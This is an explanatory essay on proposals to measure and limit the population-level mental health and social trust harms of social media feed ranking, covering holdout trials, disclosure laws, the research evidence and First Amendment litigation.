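In March 2024 Lubin wrote in The Atlantic about the "junkification" of the internet. According to the Berkman Klein Center, he argued that without big changes, such as platforms favouring human creators, generative AI may widen the gap between what gets views and what gets lost, and may lead to more abuse. He considered remedies including less focus on engagement and public health tools to monitor groups such as teenagers. The same month he took part in a workshop on accountability infrastructure for social media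 and large language models, which is listed on his Berkman Klein Center profile page. AI-generated content makes interference worse, because a holdout group whose feed left out synthetic videos would still be affected if human creators had given up.

*Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed successor to the white paper, describes what a court could order if one of the many American lawsuits against platforms ends in a settlement or a win for the plaintiffs. Gilbert isn't a co-author. Lubin and two co-authors disclose that an attorney general has retained them as experts in social media litigation, so they have a professional interest in such cases.

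The plan has two parts. Inside the company, a group of users called a "universal holdout" would receive no product updates except those it would be unethical to withhold, typically for six or twelve months. The company would also have to show outside experts its goals, experiments and their results. Outside the company, researchers would survey users over several years and compare platforms. Both parts would include close study of the heaviest users, perhaps the top 1 or 0.1 per cent.

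The long holdout helps with the slow drift described above, but Lubin and colleagues concede that ordinary health measures may not be sensitive to short-term design changes. They would therefore leave long-term health measures to the outside surveys and have the company's experiments track intermediate signs such as bad experiences, body image and sleep. One model is an Instagram survey in which 21 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen something in the past week that made them feel worse about themselves.

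This is a considerable retreat from the white paper, whose attraction was that a randomised trial would measure depression directly. In the new plan, randomisation can show that a design causes bad experiences, but the evidence linking those experiences to later illness is mainly observational, and unhappy teenagers may simply report more bad experiences. Lubin and colleagues say that surveying enough of the holdout group about their health would strengthen the evidence for that link, but they treat this as optional. They also note that users strongly influence each other, yet their holdout is made up of individual users rather than communities.

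Lubin and Gilbert also argue that companies' own figures understate harm. Facebook reported that 0.08 per cent of views were of content that broke its rules on bullying, while 11 per cent of 13-to-15-year-olds reported being bullied within a week. Both figures could be accurate, because the first is a share of views and the second is a share of teenagers. A teenager who looks at 200 posts a day sees 1,400 a week, and at Facebook's rate about one of those would break the bullying rules. This difference is a good reason to publish surveys of people alongside counts of posts.

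Consent remains unresolved. The white paper proposes notifying participants without telling them the research question. Lubin and colleagues admit that courts would have to accept platforms' existing experimental practices, which differ from the standards for health trials. The public may object. In *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub reports scepticism about social media experiments and says nearly 40 per cent of users value transparency above any other factor.

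### Laws on disclosing experiments

A more modest approach is to make companies reveal the results of experiments they already run. Lubin argued for this in Lawfare in July 2023. The Berkman Klein Center's *How Tech Regulation Can Leverage Product Experimentation Results* (2023) quotes him calling access to those results "a simple, powerful step toward effective transparency".

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million EU users to assess their risks every year, including risks to public health. In *How to Assess Platform Impact on Mental Health and Civic Norms*, Lubin and Gilbert (2023) predicted that most systemic harms would be very hard to identify through these assessments because, as far as they knew, platforms didn't regularly measure mental health effects. They compared the problem to studying the outcomes of a drug trial without knowing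 who took the drug.

Minnesota has gone further on experiments. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025), platforms must describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including its conditions and results. The duty took effect on 1 July 2025 and covers platforms with more than 10,000 monthly active account holders in the state. A company could avoid this duty by running smaller tests, but the illustration above suggests it would learn little from them. The greater weakness is that the required results concern how much users view or engage with content that they consider low-quality, that goes against their stated preferences or that breaks the platform's rules. None of these results measures depression or trust, so a company could comply fully without learning whether its users' health had changed.

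Thorburn, Stray and Bengani (2024) warn in *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* that a company may stop testing its effects on society if it has to publish the results. They conclude that people outside the platforms need some power to start experiments. Lubin and Gilbert's scheme avoids this problem by making the health measure compulsory, but Minnesota's law doesn't. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued to block the disclosure rules on the day they took effect, as MLex's *NetChoice sues Minnesota over social media disclosure law* (2025) reports.

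## Disputes over the evidence and over free speech

To limit the effects of social media feeds on a population, a government needs evidence that platforms cause measurable harm and legal authority to act on it. Researchers disagree about the harm, and NetChoice, the trade association that sued Minnesota, has disputed the legal authority in one state after another.

### What Lubin and Gilbert relied on

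In their 2023 white paper, Lubin and Gilbert write that earlier research has "convincingly demonstrated" systemic effects of social media on mental health and trust, citing a running review of studies that the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge maintain. Later they cite the same review when they write that the existence of discrete harms from platforms "remains highly contested". The second statement describes the field in 2023 better.

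They also cite quasi-experimental studies, which rely on natural experiments like John Snow's. In one, Luca Braghieri and co-authors compared students who already had Facebook with students who didn't, which was possible because the site opened to different American colleges at different times in its early years. Depression rose by 9 per cent over its baseline and anxiety by 12 per cent, in data with 359,827 observations. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted these results from a 2023 advisory by the US Surgeon General in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), a decision about an Ohio law.

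Each campus got Facebook all at once, so this design largely avoids the interference that affects holdouts of individual users. But Facebook had no News Feed until September 2006, and for most of the study period students were looking up each other's profiles. The study is good evidence that a social network can harm a population, but very little evidence about ranking, which the white paper wants to regulate.

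Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, released internal documents in 2021 and testified to Congress. Lubin and Gilbert write that her testimony confirmed that the mental health of younger Instagram users depends heavily on how the platform recommends content. "Confirmed" is too strong. In the best-known internal slide, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The figure measures what the girls believed about the cause, and there was no comparison group.

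### Whether everyone breathes the same air

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review of research published in Nature, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) conclude that most people see little false and inflammatory content. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but they made up about 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in the News Feed. Around that election, 1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to links from dubious websites. On YouTube, 6.3 per cent of users accounted for 79.8 per cent of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020. The review also concludes that recommendation algorithms tend, on average, to push people towards moderate content and offer extreme content mainly to those who have sought it out.

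Exposure this lopsided fits badly with a picture of pollution, because everyone in a smoky town breathes roughly the same air, whether they like it or not. It looks more like heavy drinking, where a few people seek out and consume most of the alcohol. Population averages are a poor way to find that kind of harm. If a feed raises the rate of positive depression screens by ten percentage points among 1 per cent of users and has no effect on anyone else, the overall rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point. Starting from the earlier illustration's rate of 20 per cent, a trial would need about 2.5 million people in each group to detect that rise. Budak and colleagues therefore want to hold platforms accountable for the extremes of the distribution.

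But harm can spread widely even when exposure is concentrated. The review reports that less than 1 per cent of Americans consumed 85 per cent of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. If some of them skipped a vaccine as a result, they could infect people who had never seen the content, which is an externality in the ordinary sense.

The review also explicitly leaves out mental health and social trust, the two harms Lubin and Gilbert would start with. It weakens their claims about disinformation and conspiracy thinking, but it doesn't apply to the case of the fourteen-year-old with her three hundred photographs, because ordinary party photographs are neither false nor extreme, and they are common in an average feed.

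### Experiments on quitting and on changing the feed

In *The social network in the dock*, published in May 2026, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman argued that the mental health case against the platforms was far from proven. He writes that many researchers find Haidt alarmist and point out that most teenagers don't appear to suffer from social media, though a small minority do. He quotes the psychologist Candice Odgers, who reports that hundreds of researchers have looked for large effects and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations".

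The largest experiment on quitting had a similar result. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They paid a random group to deactivate for six weeks and the rest to deactivate for one. The six-week group did better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Under the same bell-curve assumptions used for the emotional contagion study, improving everybody's score by 0.06 standard deviations would cut the share in serious trouble from 5 per cent to about 4.4 per cent. Exploratory results suggested that the Facebook benefit came mostly from people over 35 and the Instagram benefit from women under 25.

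Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) pooled ten other studies of abstaining from social media, with 4,674 participants, and found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. This is compatible with the effect of 0.06 that Allcott and colleagues found. Detecting an effect that small takes about 4,400 people in each group, so the pooled studies were probably too small to detect it.

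Quitting removes the whole product, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of the ranking. An experiment by Piccardi and colleagues (2025), published in Science, came closer. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) used a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the feed. Moving these posts shifted users' feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

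The experiment supports the claim that ranking can alter a social attitude, because the extension did not change the supply of posts. But it measured dislike of the other party, not depression or general trust, and the extension assessed each post by its content, much as a moderator would. An experiment that compared engagement optimisation with some other goal, and measured depression over a year, would be much better evidence. The published experiments provide evidence of a small average effect from using these platforms, probably larger in some groups, but little evidence of how much of that effect comes from the ranking.

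### Whether uncertainty justifies limits

Lubin and Gilbert treat the dispute as a reason to adopt their scheme. They write that the scheme is a procedure, which is an asset when there is significant uncertainty. They argue that society must first be able to observe causal connections, even if no one can explain them yet.

This is a persuasive argument for measurement. Adding a short questionnaire to existing experiments is fairly cheap, and the results could change policy either way. The argument needs some prior evidence of harm, because otherwise a government could use it to demand depression surveys from supermarkets. The college study and the deactivation experiment seem to provide enough.

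Uncertainty doesn't justify limits, and the white paper applies them only to demonstrated harms. Somebody still has to decide in advance how large a harm triggers a rollback. Someone who doubts the harms could accept such a rule, since a harmless product would usually pass, but the rule's strictness would depend almost entirely on the threshold. A threshold of 0.02 standard deviations might catch many products, while an effect as small as that of quitting Facebook altogether wouldn't trigger a threshold of 0.2. Lubin and Gilbert describe their standard as high. If true effects are close to those that Allcott and colleagues found, a high standard would almost never trigger a rollback, and the scheme would be useful mainly for what it revealed.

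A defender of stricter rules could answer that waiting also does harm, particularly to children. Australia didn't wait, and banned under-16s from holding social media accounts in December 2025. Zuckerman writes that the ban seems to have done little to keep them off social media.

### Ranking as editorial choice

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech or of the press, and courts have long applied it to an editor's choice of what to print and where. If ranking a feed is the same sort of choice, then ordering a company to restore last quarter's ranking is like ordering a newspaper to redo its front page. In its notice about the 2022 essay, CHAI calls the harms that moderation misses "non-speech issues", but the objection is that the law may treat them as speech issues.

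The Supreme Court gave the objection considerable support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate. The majority wrote that platforms engage in expression when they choose "what third-party speech to display and how to display it". It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered. It also expressly declined to address feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave, without regard to independent content standards, which is close to a description of pure engagement optimisation. A company that ranks only by predicted viewing time may therefore have a weaker claim to be an editor than one that ranks by its own judgement of what is worth seeing. Real feeds do some of both, so it is unclear how much this exception would help a regulator.

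Lubin and Gilbert reply that companies could adopt the scheme voluntarily, in which case the First Amendment wouldn't apply. They are right about the law, but they also report in the white paper that many people who attempted such work inside the companies later left, not always by choice. They add that foreign governments could act first, because the First Amendment doesn't bind them.

The more ambitious reply is that limits would depend on health outcomes, never on anybody's viewpoint, and that no speaker would lose the right to post anything. This matters because American courts apply an easier test to content-neutral laws than to laws that discriminate by content. The latter face strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest.

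The reply works better for some harms than for others. If autoplay keeps a boy awake until two in the morning, the harm comes from how long he watched, whatever the videos showed. But when photographs make a girl miserable about her body, she is harmed through her reaction to their content. The lead opinion in *Boos v. Barry* (1988) held that listeners' reactions to speech are not "secondary effects" that a government can regulate as though they were unrelated to content. The reply is even harder to apply to lost trust in institutions, because a rule against lowering that trust would most restrict feeds that promote accurate reports of corruption.

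In the white paper's example, the rules could cover the team that decides which articles appear at the top of the New York Times app, if the Times were large enough. Lubin and Gilbert regard this as a business decision, separate from what the newsroom writes, but many editors would say that choosing the top story is most of their job.

Winning the argument could also expose the companies to more lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for what users post, and the white paper points out that if ranking is the company's own speech, the shield shouldn't cover it. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, reasoned this way in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), after a ten-year-old girl died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her.

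### Whether reporting duties would survive

The most modest reply is that reporting requirements alone might be enough in the United States. But these requirements compel companies to speak, which can also raise First Amendment objections. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the government may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement isn't unduly burdensome. Courts disagree about how far this rule extends beyond advertising.

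Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 show how disclosure and risk-assessment requirements can conflict with free speech protections. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that California probably couldn't make platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it held that the state probably couldn't make companies assess whether their online products could expose children to harmful material. In the court's view, both laws made companies express opinions on contested matters.

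A table of questionnaire scores from two randomly chosen groups is much closer to plain fact. A law that required only the table, without a conclusion, would have a better chance in court than California's. A court might still find that the table isn't "uncontroversial", and a company's lawyers could quote the white paper's admission that the harms are highly contested. The company would also have to generate the data before disclosing it, using questions it hadn't chosen. A court might regard this as ordinary product testing, but neither *Zauderer* nor the California rulings settle the question.

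### The Ohio decision

On 18 June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio, whose law requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open a social media account. NetChoice had challenged at least eight similar laws elsewhere, and courts had blocked nearly all of them.

Each of the three judges wrote an opinion. Judge Clay held that the First Amendment protects selecting content for a feed as editorial decision-making, even though the algorithms that do it are among the features that seem to harm children. He applied strict scrutiny and concluded that the law met it. Judge Ritz dissented, concluding that the law failed the same test. Judge Batchelder voted with Clay but didn't decide whether the law met strict scrutiny, because she thought NetChoice hadn't shown the full range of the law's applications, as *Moody* requires. Ohio won two to one, but only Clay held that the evidence of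 harm justified the burden on speech.

Clay applied strict scrutiny because the law's coverage depends on subject matter. The law directs courts to consider things like a site's topics and music, and it exempts comment sections on established news sites. The white paper's rules would avoid this problem because they apply based on number of users, but that also means they can't exempt the New York Times.

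In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state couldn't show that the games caused harm and its studies found only minuscule effects. Clay thought Ohio's evidence was stronger. But the two sides had agreed to forgo discovery and expert testimony, so nobody tested the studies in court, and Batchelder noted that they didn't all point to a causal relationship. The white paper's trials could supply the causal evidence that California lacked, though a judge might still compare an effect of 0.06 standard deviations to the minuscule ones in *Brown*. Clay also called parental consent a "marginal burden", a description that would be harder to apply to an order to change the ranking for every user.

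Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, describes the ruling as an unusual setback for NetChoice. The ruling has had no practical effect yet because the court agreed in August to keep Ohio from enforcing the law for now (MediaPost, *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now*, 2026). The delay gives NetChoice time to ask the Supreme Court for review, and NetChoice previewed its petition in an October filing (MediaPost, *NetChoice To SCOTUS*, 2026).

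### What governments have adopted

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to the white paper. It requires platforms to assess the risk of serious harm to people's mental well-being and to reduce the risks they find, if necessary by changing their recommender systems. Independent auditors check compliance. The law restricts design and requires platforms to consider outcomes, but it doesn't require anyone to measure those outcomes with a trial or a standard questionnaire. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law through addictive features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The Commission faulted TikTok's risk assessment but didn't need to show that depression had risen among users.

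On 26 August 2026, Meta reached a settlement with a coalition of US state attorneys general that restricts how it designs its products. *Unpacking the Public Health Turn in Internet Regulation* (Alvarez Ugarte, 2026) describes commitments to limit engagement features, collect less data about children and withhold some features that researchers have linked to mental health harms. None of these commitments requires Meta to measure the health of a population. Because Meta agreed to the terms, the settlement leaves the First Amendment question open.

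Mackiewicz (2026) reports in *Is the Kids Online Safety Act the 'Social Reckoning'* that two children's safety bills are before Congress. The House passed the KIDS Act in June and a Senate committee advanced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in August, but the full Senate hadn't voted by 30 September. KOSA mainly restricts design. Platforms would have to limit features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users known to be minors, and offer them a way out of personalised recommendations. The bill also includes a duty of care, under which a company could be liable for design features that contribute to clinically diagnosable symptoms. Outcomes would therefore matter in court, though this is different from monitoring them across a population. The House left the duty of care out of its bill, citing concerns about free speech.

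Rules that name particular features assume that a feature has the same effect on every platform. Mackiewicz describes a computer model in which researchers compared popularity-based ranking with chronological order on different kinds of platform. Ranking by popularity cut the average informativeness of what users saw by 92 per cent on a platform built like TikTok. The ranking method made almost no difference on a platform built like Reddit. If real platforms vary even half as much, a legislature that bans a feature will sometimes ban it where it is harmless, and testing each product would be a better guide.

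Alvarez Ugarte sees this as part of a wider turn towards public health. A project at CELE, a research centre on freedom of expression, has identified 77 bills and statutes, mostly in US states, that treat technology as a risk to be restricted. He accepts that health is a legitimate reason to limit rights, but argues that each limit must also be necessary and proportional because these services carry information. He says governments should judge this one mechanism at a time, "at retail rather than wholesale", and ask whether a less restrictive measure would work.

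By that standard, the white paper's test of a single launch looks better than most of the 77, because it measures the effect of one change in one product on a defined group. The test of an entire product looks worse, because a rollback would also remove features that had hurt nobody. Even a perfect trial would show only that a change did harm. Someone would have to test separately whether a warning, a different default or a limit for teenagers alone would have remedied it.
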